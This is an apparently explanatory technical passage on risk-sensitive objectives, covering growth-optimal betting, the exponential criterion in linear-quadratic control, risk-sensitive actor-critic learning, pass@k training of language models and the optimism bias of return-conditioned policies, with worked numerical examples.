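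The two sides disagree even about what Ford and Kay's criticism was. Ford and Kay call growth-optimal approaches "always incompatible" with expected utility theory, while their eleven opponents say they claimed the two are equivalent. *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (Ford and Kay, 2024) responds that the opponents misread the criticism and did not answer it.

A thought experiment quoted in a comment on *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* shows how ranking by growth rate can go wrong. One process reduces 10,000 dollars to half a cent over three rounds. The other gives a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 million dollars and otherwise nothing. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any chance of losing everything gives the second process the lower growth rate, so the rule ranks the first process higher. A gambler who intends to keep betting has good reason to avoid total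 loss, but three rounds are too few to justify avoiding it however bad the alternative is.

Samuelson was right that the mathematics of long runs does not require a player to make growth the goal. But most players in the coin toss have a strong practical reason to choose it, because the alternative is near-certain ruin with a tiny chance of a fortune.

### Pooling the bets

Mean wealth becomes an achievable goal when many players share their results. Suppose each member of a group bets everything on a separate coin each round, and the group then divides its total wealth equally. Two players still lose about 0.2 per cent a round in the long run, but three gain 1.6 per cent, ten gain about 4 per cent and a hundred gain 4.9 per cent. According to *Ergodicity*, the group's wealth grows at the same rate as its expected value in the limit of infinitely many cooperators.

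Money has to be shared between accounts during the game. If the owner of 1,000 separate accounts only adds them up at the end, the average after ten rounds will usually be within about 10 per cent of the expected 163. After 100 rounds it will usually be far below the expected 13,150, because only one account in 62,000 gets 71 heads or more.

The coins must also be independent. If everyone bets on the same toss, the pool rises and falls exactly as one player's wealth would, and the best stake is again a quarter. Robson, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, also distinguish risks that affect individuals separately from those that affect everyone together. They show that growth under shared risk is equivalent to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio, which is Kelly's problem. A company that runs a thousand copies of one trading agent in one market is therefore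 much closer to a single gambler than one would expect from the number of copies.

### Reward or objective

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* presents the growth criterion as especially suitable for machines, which have no psychology to explain their attitude to risk. But a machine's owner does have preferences, and the designer must decide where to encode them.

One option is to make the reward the change in log wealth. The rewards of a run then add up to the total change in log wealth, and a risk-neutral agent will stake a quarter of its wealth each round. It will do so at any discount factor, since a round's expected reward is g(f) whatever happened before. This fits Sutton and Barto's proposal that a sum of rewards can express any goal.

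But the logarithm is only appropriate while gains compound. Suppose the player instead bets a fixed 10 every round, gaining 5 or losing 4, and a backer covers any debts. The average gain is 0.5 a round, both across players and along one run, so a player who wants the most money in the long run should always accept. An agent with logarithmic rewards still refuses whenever it has less than 20.

The other option is to keep the reward in money and put the attitude to risk in the objective, for instance by maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth. The designer can then change the objective without redefining the reward, and the record of rewards still shows how much money the agent made. This makes learning harder, because standard algorithms calculate the value of a run by adding its rewards, and the logarithm of a total is not the sum of the logarithms of its parts.

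## A linear regulator with an adjustable attitude to risk

An exponential avoids the difficulty the logarithm raised at the end of the last section, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials of its terms. Howard and Matheson introduced it into sequential decision problems in 1972. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) brought it into control engineering, and Peter Whittle's work then drew wide attention to it, according to *Risk-sensitive control, single controller games and linear programming* (2023).

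Jacobson and Whittle studied a *regulator*, a controller that holds a system near a set point. The system is linear, so its next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and a random disturbance with a normal distribution. The cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the distance from the set point and the square of the effort. An ordinary regulator minimises the expected total cost C. The risk-sensitive regulator minimises

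(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)],

where θ sets the attitude to risk and θ = 0 stands for the plain mean. The result is the fixed cost that the controller considers exactly as bad as the uncertain one. Al Ahdab and Leth (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, compare a sure cost of 5 with an even chance of 0 or 10. At θ = 0.1 the gamble is as bad as a sure cost of 6.20, so the controller pays the 5. At θ = −0.1 it is only as bad as 3.80, so the controller gambles.

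Expanding the exponential shows where this comes from. The expectation of exp(θC) is 1 + θE[C] + ½θ²E[C²] + …, and taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives

E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C) + …

For small θ, the criterion is therefore approximately the mean-variance score, with θ/2 as the weight on variance. The remaining terms add skewness and every higher moment. They also correct the mean-variance score's worst fault, which is that it can rank a plan above one that does at least as well in every outcome. The full criterion never does this, because the exponential always rises with cost.

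Here, positive θ means risk-averse. The sign may differ in the original papers. In Whittle's *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981), for example, −θ measures risk aversion.

### One step

Suppose the state is x, the controller adds u, and the disturbance w has mean 0 and variance 1. The next state is x + u + w, and the cost is ½u² + ½(x + u + w)². The exponential of θ times the last term has the expectation

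E[exp(½θ(x + u + w)²)] = (1 − θ)^(−½) × exp(½θq′(x + u)²), with q′ = 1/(1 − θ),

which follows from multiplying by the normal density and completing the square in w. The criterion is then

½u² + ½q′(x + u)² − log(1 − θ)/(2θ).

The last term does not depend on u. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives u + q′(x + u) = 0, so the best action is

u = −q′x/(1 + q′).

The ordinary regulator has the same formula with q′ = 1. Risk aversion makes the controller act as if the penalty for distance from the set point were larger than it is. The table shows the results from a starting state of 3.

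| θ | Gain | Position aimed at | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 4.26 | 0.76 |

The risk-averse regulator reacts more strongly because the variance of the cost, (x + u)² + ½, depends on where the controller aims and not on how much effort it uses. A disturbance of a given size can add more to the cost far from the set point, where the quadratic cost is steeper. Effort adds a known amount to the cost, and the risk-averse controller accepts that increase to aim closer to the set point. A high gain can be dangerous in a system that responds late, as the X-15 example will show.

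The result also depends on where the noise enters. If the action itself were subject to noise with a standard deviation equal to the action's size, the risk-neutral gain would be one third. Raising the gain from there would increase the variance of the cost, so mild risk aversion would lower the gain.

Noise does not affect the ordinary regulator's gain, which is 0.5 in this example. Engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*. Jacobson noted that the risk-sensitive controller lacks it. With θ = 0.5, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.1 lowers its gain from 0.67 to 0.51.

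### Planning over many steps

Over a longer run, the controller can plan backwards with this criterion, which it can't do with variance. Al Ahdab and Leth show that this is possible because the controller can replace the uncertain future from a given state with its equivalent fixed cost, add the cost of the current step, and apply the criterion again. This gives the same answer as applying the criterion once to the total cost.

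This works because exp(θ(a + b)) = exp(θa) × exp(θb). Costs already incurred multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor, so they can't change the ranking. At θ = 1, an even chance of a cost of 4 or 6 is as bad as a certain cost of 5.43 wherever it occurs in the plan, but its contribution to the overall variance depends on the plan's other branches, as in the earlier coin-toss example. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of online notes based on Whittle's work, points out that only linear and exponential functions have the property that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the equivalent certain cost.

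In the linear problem, the equivalent future cost from state x is ½px² plus a constant. The lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* derive a backward recursion for p. When the noise variance is 1, each step of the recursion replaces p with p/(1 − θp) and then applies the ordinary regulator's formula. If the one-step example is repeated indefinitely with a cost of ½x² + ½u² per step, the gain settles at 0.37 for θ = −1, 0.62 for θ = 0 and 0.88 for θ = 0.4.

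The slides also give results for a larger system, a chain of linked states in which the final cost depends only on the last state. Raising the risk parameter from 0 to 1.25 increased the mean cost by about 5 per cent and cut its standard deviation by 8 per cent. Raising it further to 2 increased the mean by another 15 per cent but cut the standard deviation by only 2 per cent more. The benefit of this further increase is in the extreme outcomes. *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) found the same pattern in simulated runs, where a larger θ thinned the high-cost tail and a smaller θ produced a greedy controller that aimed for low cost but sometimes incurred a very high one.

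Discounting breaks the simple recursion. The discount γ^t shrinks a cost that lies t steps ahead, and the criterion values smaller gambles closer to their mean. With θ = 1 and γ = 0.9, a controller would rather accept a certain cost of 7 now than an even chance of 0 or 10 now. If the same choice lies 22 steps ahead, it prefers the gamble. The best policy therefore depends on the time as well as the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) recounts that Porteus proposed a different formulation in 1975 that requires consistency between stages. Applying the same θ at every step gives a fixed policy, but for a somewhat different objective.

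### Breakdown and euphoria

The one-step calculation fails at θ = 1. The normal distribution makes a large disturbance w rarer by a factor of exp(−½w²), while the criterion multiplies its weight by exp(½θw²). Below θ = 1, the product of these factors shrinks as w grows, and the expected exponential cost is finite. At θ = 1 they cancel, and the expected cost is infinite for every action, so the controller has no basis for choosing between actions. Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown". *Risk Sensitive Utility* describes a decision maker whose pessimism "completely overrides the assurances given by known statistical behavior".

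However, those notes give a critical value that works out to 2 for this example. At that value the control formula, which simplifies to u = −x/(2 − θ), becomes infinite. The notes wrongly say that any smaller θ meets the condition for a finite expectation. When θ is between 1 and 2, the formula still produces finite gains, such as 2 at θ = 1.5, but no action has a finite score. The breakdown point is properly the lower value, 1, in line with *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, which defines breakdown as the criterion being infinite for all policies.

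A longer run lowers the threshold because costs accumulate. In the repeated example, the recursion breaks down when θp reaches 1, which happens at θ = 1 with one step to go and at about θ = 0.59 with two. The threshold approaches 0.5 as the run lengthens. A value of θ that is harmless in a short test can therefore leave a longer task without a solution. The shape of the noise matters even more. If large disturbances became rarer only as exp(−|w|), every positive θ would cause breakdown, because the quadratic cost in the exponent would eventually outgrow |w|.

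The risk-seeking counterpart is "euphoria", which *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls "euphoric breakdown". It can't occur in the example as it stands, because the cost can't fall below zero and so neither can an action's score. As θ becomes more negative, the gain only falls towards zero, and the controller does less and less to correct the state. Euphoria becomes possible if the designer rewards distance by subtracting ½(next state)² from the cost instead of adding it. At θ = −1, rare but enormous rewards then dominate the expectation and every action scores minus infinity, so the controller again has no reason to prefer one action to another.

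### An imagined opponent

The same criterion describes a controller that is risk-neutral but distrusts its model of the noise. Let Q be the distribution that the controller expects the disturbances to have, and P any alternative. Let P* be Q reweighted by exp(θC) and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence of P from P* and rearranging gives

E_P[C] − (1/θ) KL(P‖Q) = (1/θ) log E_Q[exp(θC)] − (1/θ) KL(P‖P*).

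A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For positive θ, the left side is therefore largest at P = P*, which means that

(1/θ) log E_Q[exp(θC)] = max over P of {E_P[C] − (1/θ) KL(P‖Q)}.

The controller plans as if an opponent chose the distribution of the disturbances to raise the controller's cost, while incurring a penalty of 1/θ for each unit of divergence from the expected distribution. Whittle called this opponent the "phantom other". When θ is negative, the phantom chooses the distribution to lower the cost instead.

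In the one-step example with x = 3 and θ = 0.5, the opponent gives the disturbance a mean of 1, away from the set point, and a variance of 2. The ordinary regulator would correct half of the expected error. With an expected push of 1, that is half of 3 + 1, which gives the risk-averse action of −2. At θ = −1 the expected push is 1 toward the set point, so the controller corrects half of 3 − 1. This restores a version of certainty equivalence, which Whittle proved for the general problem. The controller acts as if the disturbance were known, but the assumed value is biased.

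*Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2025) applies this duality to a controller that also randomises its actions to explore. The opponent can shift the means of the disturbances and of the random part of the actions, but not their spread. In the one-step example, this restriction would leave the best action unchanged, because the extra spread from an unrestricted opponent only adds a constant to the cost.

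The divergence term penalizes the opponent for choosing disturbances that are improbable under the expected noise distribution. A heavier penalty restrains the opponent, so the controller is less cautious. Breakdown occurs when the penalty is too small to limit the disturbance. A disturbance of size w raises the controller's cost by about ½w² and incurs a penalty of w²/(2θ), so once θ reaches 1, the opponent can gain without limit by increasing w. The threshold would rise to θ = 2 only if the controller could see the disturbance before acting.

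### Robust control

The dual form bounds the mean cost when the model is wrong. If the true disturbances have a divergence of at most ε from the expected ones, the mean cost is at most the criterion plus ε/θ. With x = 3 and θ = 0.5, the criterion is 3.69. Noise with its mean shifted by 1 has a divergence of ½, so the mean cost can't exceed 4.69. If the shift is away from the set point, the mean cost is 4.5, compared with 4.75 for the ordinary regulator. But when the model is right, the mean cost is 3, compared with 2.75 for the ordinary regulator.

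*H-infinity control* goes further and assigns no probabilities to the disturbances. In a regulator problem, it limits the largest possible ratio of the summed squares of the states and actions to the summed squares of the disturbances that caused them. In the repeated example, the ordinary regulator's largest ratio is 3.6, which a steady push in one direction approaches. A regulator with a gain of 1 reduces this to 2, the lowest any controller can achieve, but under ordinary noise its summed squares of states and actions are about 24 per cent higher on average.

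The breakdown threshold of 0.5 in the long-run problem is one divided by this lowest ratio, and the risk-averse gain rises to 1 as θ approaches this threshold. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) describes how the infinite-horizon risk-sensitive problem implicitly limits this ratio in general. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that the risk-sensitive regulator nonetheless needs a probability model of the noise, whereas H-infinity control considers the worst case.

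Economists use the same equivalence for decision makers who doubt their forecasts. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes a robust decision maker who plans with a probability distribution deliberately tilted "against himself" and shows that recursive risk-sensitive preferences lead to the same decisions.

### Learning the policy from samples

An agent that doesn't know the equations of its system has to estimate the criterion from experience. The papers below use returns instead of costs and write the risk parameter as β, where negative values mean risk aversion. Most of them use *actor-critic* methods, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are.

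The critic can represent the criterion in two ways, and both cause problems. One is to work with the logarithm, but the expectation has to be taken before the logarithm, and the agent observes only one next state at a time. For a single outcome, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so in the gamble between 0 and 10 the agent's estimates would average 5, the risk-neutral answer, at every setting of the risk parameter.

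Alternatively, the critic can learn the expected exponential. Sample averages are then correct, but the numbers become too large or too small to work with. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, where each step earns 1, the exponential for a 500-step run is about 10^217 at β = 1 and 10^−217 at β = −1.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) took the second route with a method called R-AC, and also tested an exponential version of REINFORCE. They trained the REINFORCE agents to balance a pole of one length and tested them on poles between 40 and 160 per cent of that length. The risk-sensitive agents learned faster than the ordinary agent and did better when the pole length changed, although average returns on the original pole were not significantly different.

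This happened at both β = −0.1 and β = 0.1, so it is weak evidence that pessimism produced the robustness. The KL argument implies protection against harmful changes only for the risk-averse agent. Noorani and colleagues suggest that optimism can speed up learning by giving more weight to lucky outcomes, an effect examined in the next section.

In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained an exponential critic on CartPole with β set to −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. For positive β, the critic's estimates and the corrections to its network became enormous. For negative β, both were close to zero and the critic learned almost nothing.

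The remedy, rsEAC, stores the logarithm of the exponential value but still trains on errors in the exponential itself, which avoids the bias. Each correction is then the product of a factor between −1 and 1 and a single exponential that can be huge or tiny. The algorithm rescales that exponential across each batch of data and clips it. With this change, it learned an optimal policy for all four settings.

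They then added random noise to the rewards in one region of each of several simulated robot tasks, so that entering it increased the spread of returns. On a pendulum, rsEAC went to the noisy region at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1, with high returns in both cases, while R-AC learned poor policies. rsEAC also avoided the noise and outperformed R-AC on all three walking and swimming robots. Its final performance was similar to that of a method that penalises the variance of rewards, except on the most complex robot, where rsEAC did better.

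Large risk parameters remain a problem. On a grid with a cliff and random slips, an agent with β = −10 learned values so extreme that it couldn't reach its goal. Better arithmetic would not entirely solve this, because each extra step multiplies the exponential by e^10, about 22,000, while the probability of extra steps caused by slips falls far too slowly to offset that growth. Without discounting, the expectation would be infinite. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their method may not stabilise learning in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

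β is hard to tune partly because it depends on the units of reward. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, suggest running a risk-neutral policy first and setting β to ρ times its mean return divided by the variance of its return, with ρ between −1 and 1. At ρ = −1, the variance penalty is half the mean return.

Their own algorithm, Relaxed-RS-AC, replaces the logarithm with the KL formula and uses a learned model of the next state as the altered distribution. But they train this model to match the real transitions, not the pessimistic ones. They show that once it does, the critic in effect learns risk-neutral values with an added penalty for unpredictable transitions. The critic's values are multiplied by β, so when β is negative, dividing by it to recover the reward scale turns the penalty into a bonus. The supposedly risk-averse agent then favors unpredictable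 transitions, so its results are hard to attribute to the exponential criterion.

Some of those results look as expected. In the cliff-walking task, the agent's average path was 17 moves long at β = −0.01 and 15 at β = 0.01, and the longer path stayed further from the edge. In a test on share prices from 2021 to 2023, all three risk-averse settings made money and all four others lost at least half of it. Jonnalagadda and colleagues attribute the losses to exponential amplification, but the largest loss, 90 per cent, came at β = 0, where the algorithm uses no exponential.

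Two of the profitable settings also have negative Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return by its spread. A compounded gain requires a positive average return, so the reported gains and ratios contradict each other. The setting that did best on the validation data gained 22 per cent, less than half as much as a rival method based on CVaR, which also had a smaller maximum loss.

They also simulated insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, using an agent that could see only the current blood glucose. The risk-neutral controller overcorrected and drove the patient's glucose to a fatal low, while the risk-averse one kept it stable. Here the risk-averse controller acted more gently than the risk-neutral one, the reverse of what happened with the regulator. Insulin can itself cause a fatal low, whereas the regulator's effort has a known cost and only reduces its exposure to the noise.

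## Learning from the highest returns

Training an agent with a positive β gives extra weight to its highest returns. Other methods do this without an exponential, either by scoring a batch of attempts by its maximum return or by imitating only the successful trajectories. These approaches are appropriate mainly when failed attempts have no harmful consequences.

Suppose the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 0.5, half of what the steady plan always pays. If the agent keeps only the best of k attempts, k gambles bring in 10 unless all of them lose, so the expected best is

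10(1 − 0.95^k).

This is 0.5 for one attempt, 0.98 for two, 1.43 for three and 4.01 for ten, while the best of any number of steady attempts is 1. With three or more attempts, always gambling beats never gambling by this measure, even though a single gamble has half the expected return of a steady attempt.

Mixing gambles and steady attempts can be better than using only one kind. Two gambles and one steady attempt have an expected best of 1.88, because the steady attempt guarantees at least 1. If the agent must draw all three attempts independently from one policy, its highest expected best is 1.62, which it gets by gambling about 70 per cent of the time. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) traces this objective to Koyamada and colleagues, who called it ReMax. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) recounts their finding that maximising ReMax when the reward function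 is uncertain leads to a policy that varies its actions.

### Training for the best of k

The objective suits language models that write proofs or programs, because a proof checker or a set of tests can pick out an attempt that works, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds *pass@k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@1 is p.

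Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately and so maximises pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis of Google DeepMind instead reward attempts as members of groups. The model makes n attempts at a problem, and their method considers every possible group of k among them. A group scores 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's credit is the total score of the groups it belongs to, divided by the number of possible groups. With 16 attempts and groups of eight, each attempt belongs to half the groups. If only one attempt is correct, it gets a credit of 0.5 because all its groups score 1, while each wrong attempt gets 0.23 because 7 in 15 of its groups include the correct one. Once nine attempts are correct, every group contains a correct answer, so all attempts get the same credit and the model learns nothing more from the problem. For graded rewards, a group's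 score is its highest reward.

The paper illustrates the effect with a one-dimensional version of the cliff. The policy picks a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward is the square of that number up to 1 and zero beyond it. As k grows, the best mean for the distribution moves closer to 1. More attempts exceed 1, but at least one of the others is likely to land just below it.

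Training language models for groups of eight improved the best of 16 attempts but made single attempts slightly worse. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task | One attempt, trained for k = 1 | One attempt, trained for k = 8 | Best of 16, trained for k = 1 | Best of 16, trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
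| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

Making the model's answers more random doesn't have the same effect. A bonus for randomness, tuned separately for each model and task, raised Gemma's best-of-16 score in programming only to 65.3.

### The cost to a single attempt

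The loss on single attempts arises because one set of model parameters has to serve many problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that pass@1 and pass@k can't conflict on any one problem, since both rise whenever p rises.

A small increase in p, the model's success rate on a single attempt, raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, this factor is about 5.6 on a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, and less than a millionth on one that it solves 90 per cent of the time. Training on pass@8 therefore gives almost no weight to the easy problem. Suppose an update raises the hard problem's success rate from 5 to 6 per cent and lowers the easy one's from 90 to 87. Average pass@1 falls by 1 percentage point, but average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points, because eight attempts at the easy problem still almost never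 all fail.

Barakat and colleagues observed this in five training runs on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent, but pass@1 had fallen by more, from 70.1 to 67.7. The directions in which the two objectives would change the parameters were almost unrelated at the start (cosine similarity 0.03) and partly opposed at the end (−0.25). Barakat and colleagues point out that single attempts matter wherever time is short or no reliable checker exists.

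Their explanation applies to rewards of 0 or 1. With graded rewards, the objectives can conflict on a single problem, as they do for the gamble and the steady plan.

This loss of single-attempt accuracy can be avoided, at least in some cases. Walder and Karkhanis trained one model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1, and it improved on groups of every size without losing accuracy on single attempts. On an easy subset of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, training for k = 8 even raised Gemma's single-attempt score to 26.7 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for ordinary training, which had stalled. Rewarding groups of attempts probably helped by encouraging the model to try different answers until it had some successes to learn from.

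Other methods can also raise both scores. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 19.2 to 46.6 per cent on single attempts and from 62.7 to 73.9 per cent on the best of 32, although the result comes from one training run. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of its group, reached 42.6 and 69.4 per cent.

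### Exponential weights as a way to explore

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the previous section's exponential criterion to rewards, with a positive β. As β grows, the criterion moves from the mean reward towards the maximum. The paper argues that a pretrained language model already strongly prefers certain kinds of answer, so ordinary training tends to settle on the best of those and miss better answers that the model rarely tries.

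The demonstration has 100 options with fixed rewards. The best option has a reward of 1, and the policy starts out concentrated on another with a reward of 0.6. Training found the best option when β was 4 or more, but stayed at 0.6 when β was lower.

A smaller example shows how ordinary training can move away from the best option. A policy chooses a reward of 1 with probability 1 per cent, 0.6 with probability 60 per cent and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.37. A standard update changes each option's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. The option worth 0.6 is above average and common, so its score rises much faster than that of the rare best option, whose probability falls as a result. If the update instead uses exp(βr), where r is the reward and β = 10, the best option supplies almost half of the new average. The option worth 0.6 is then below average,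 and the update favours the best option. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always has this effect, but also that raising β further eventually slows learning.

Since every option pays a fixed amount, the best choice is the same at any β, and the risk-seeking objective changes only how the agent learns. Noorani and colleagues suggested the same benefit for their optimistic pole-balancing agent. Jiang and colleagues report that their method consistently improved pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks and kept or improved pass@1. They attribute the better balance between the two to a signal that never quite reaches zero on problems the model usually solves, whereas several pass@k methods drop such problems altogether.

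### Searching for a single record

The average matters even less in research, where one excellent answer is enough. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on one unsolved problem while the model is working on it. The system, TTT-Discover, makes 50 rounds of 512 attempts with the open model gpt-oss-120b, for about 500 dollars. It keeps the best solution, and the policy is not needed afterwards.

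The system trains on the exponential objective, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trouble finding a fixed β that worked well, because a large β made early training unstable and a small one gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts. It raises β until the weights on the attempts have a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weights, the same divergence that discarding half the attempts and weighting the rest equally would produce. If one attempt succeeds and the other 63 all score the same, the successful one gets about 31 per cent of the weight. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change the weights, so β no longer has to be tuned to the reward's units.

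TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in combinatorics, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. AlphaEvolve, which held the earlier record, searches with a language model whose parameters stay fixed. TTT-Discover also wrote a program for an operation used in protein-structure prediction that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It fell short of AlphaEvolve's result on a second inequality similar to the Erdős problem.

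The exponential objective explains only part of this. On the researchers' own timer, the full method produced a program that took 1,203 microseconds, compared with 1,484 when β was fixed at 2 and 1,986 when training on expected reward. TTT-Discover also starts most attempts from an earlier solution, and it favours starting points that have led to the best single result, not the best average. Without this reuse, the exponential objective reached 5,274 microseconds, barely better than the 5,329 for expected reward. These comparisons cover one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that more tuning might improve the alternatives. The number of attempts also matters, since 25,600 independent attempts at the Erdős problem beat AlphaEvolve's bound without any training.

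The method needs graded rewards, because if every attempt scores zero, all the weights are equal and the model learns nothing. *CURIO* (2026), which uses TTT-Discover as a baseline, adds a separate exploration signal based on the errors of a model that predicts how the language model's encoded state will change.

A fast program found by luck stays fast, so it makes sense to keep the best result, but only to the extent that the measurement is reliable. On another programming task, running times varied between machines with the same type of chip. A different program was fastest on each of three machines, and none of the three was significantly faster than the best human entry.

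### When every attempt counts

A lucky gamble, unlike a fast program, is no use on the next turn. Suppose an agent has chosen between the gamble and the steady plan with equal probability, and a designer trains a new policy to imitate only the trajectories that returned 10. By Bayes' rule, the share of gambles among them is

P(gamble | 10) = P(10 | gamble) × P(gamble) / P(10) = 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.025 = 1.

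Only gambles ever return 10, so the new policy always gambles. It earns an average of 0.5 a turn, less than the 0.75 of the agent it learned from. The policy imitates gambling because every return of 10 came from a gamble, but a good decision depends on how often a gamble returns 10, which is 5 per cent of the time. The filter has removed the losing gambles from the record, so gambling looks like a better choice than it is.

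This error affects *return-conditioned* policies. The best known is the Decision Transformer of 2021, a neural network trained on recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the earlier states and actions and the return that followed. To use it, the designer enters a high return as the target, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded such a return.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tested the Decision Transformer on a gambling task with three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The agent that collected the data chose each action a third of the time, so among trajectories that returned 1, a third came from this gamble and two thirds from the safe action. A policy that imitates these trajectories to get a return of 1 averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17, although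 the safe action would have met the target every time. More data can't correct this, because the proportions are already exact. The Decision Transformer's best average across all the targets tested was −0.02.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers one action that returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and another that returns 6 or 4. A Decision Transformer with a target return of 10 takes the volatile action. The Trajectory Transformer makes the same mistake for a different reason. It predicts whole trajectories, including the states that follow each action, and searches for the one with the highest return, so it in effect chooses the random outcome as well as the action. In traffic, a car that planned this way would drive as if other drivers were going to make way for it.

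Such failures were easy to miss because most of the standard tests were nearly deterministic. In a deterministic task, repeating the actions that once produced a high return will produce it again.

### Separating choices from chance

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy reliably meets a target return only if knowing that a trajectory met that target gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. A return of 10 from the gamble fails this test because it occurs only when the gamble wins.

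The remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average over similar behaviour. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, while another tries to predict the environment's next state from the cluster and the earlier states and actions. The sorting network learns clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help the other network predict the next state, so winning and losing gambles end up in the same cluster. ESPER then labels every trajectory with the mean return of its cluster and trains the policy on those labels. In the running example, gambles would be labelled 0.5 and steady attempts 1, so a target of 1 would produce the steady plan.

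ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task. On a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, it won 81 per cent of games, compared with 57 per cent for the Decision Transformer and 70 per cent for a strong method based on value estimates. Giving the return-conditioned policy 20 times as much data on 2048 made no difference. Paster and colleagues designed the tasks themselves. They warn that ESPER's training can be sensitive to its settings and needs a reasonably good model of the environment.

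Villaflor and colleagues separate choices from chance by training one model of the driver's behaviour and another of the world's responses. Their planner picks the behaviour with the best result in the worst future that the world model predicts. This removes the false optimism but makes the planner risk-averse, so it would turn down even the gamble at p = 0.15.

### Holding the world's dynamics fixed

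A designer can keep every trajectory and weight it by exp(βR), where R is its return, instead of discarding those below a target. This method has the same flaw. The gamble's average weight is 0.05e^(10β) + 0.95 and the steady plan's is e^β, so the gamble has the larger weight when β exceeds about 0.137. A policy that imitates the weighted trajectories gambles 84 per cent of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.8 per cent at β = 1.

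The same problem occurs in *control as inference*, which treats choosing an action as inferring what the agent probably did, given that it behaved optimally. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) summarises the approach from a 2018 review by Sergey Levine. In its exact form, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability in the real environment times the exponential of its total reward. This changes the odds of the gamble as well as the choice of whether to take it. At β = 1, gambles in the weighted record win 99.9 per cent of the time. In terms of the previous section's KL formula, the agent plans as if an imagined helper could shift the odds in its favour.

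Practical methods avoid this by holding the environment's dynamics fixed and changing only the policy. They maximise the mean return minus 1/β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference. For a single choice, the solution weights each action by the exponential of β times its *mean* return, which is e^(0.5β) for the gamble and e^β for the steady plan. The steady plan now has the larger weight at every positive β. The policy chooses the gamble 38 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 8 per cent at β = 5.

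When nothing in the environment is random, the exact and practical forms of the exponential objective favour the same actions. Russo notes that text generation by a language model meets this condition, since choosing a word just adds it to the text. The objective is therefore much safer in TTT-Discover than it would be in gambling, where outcomes are random.

### When imitating success is an improvement

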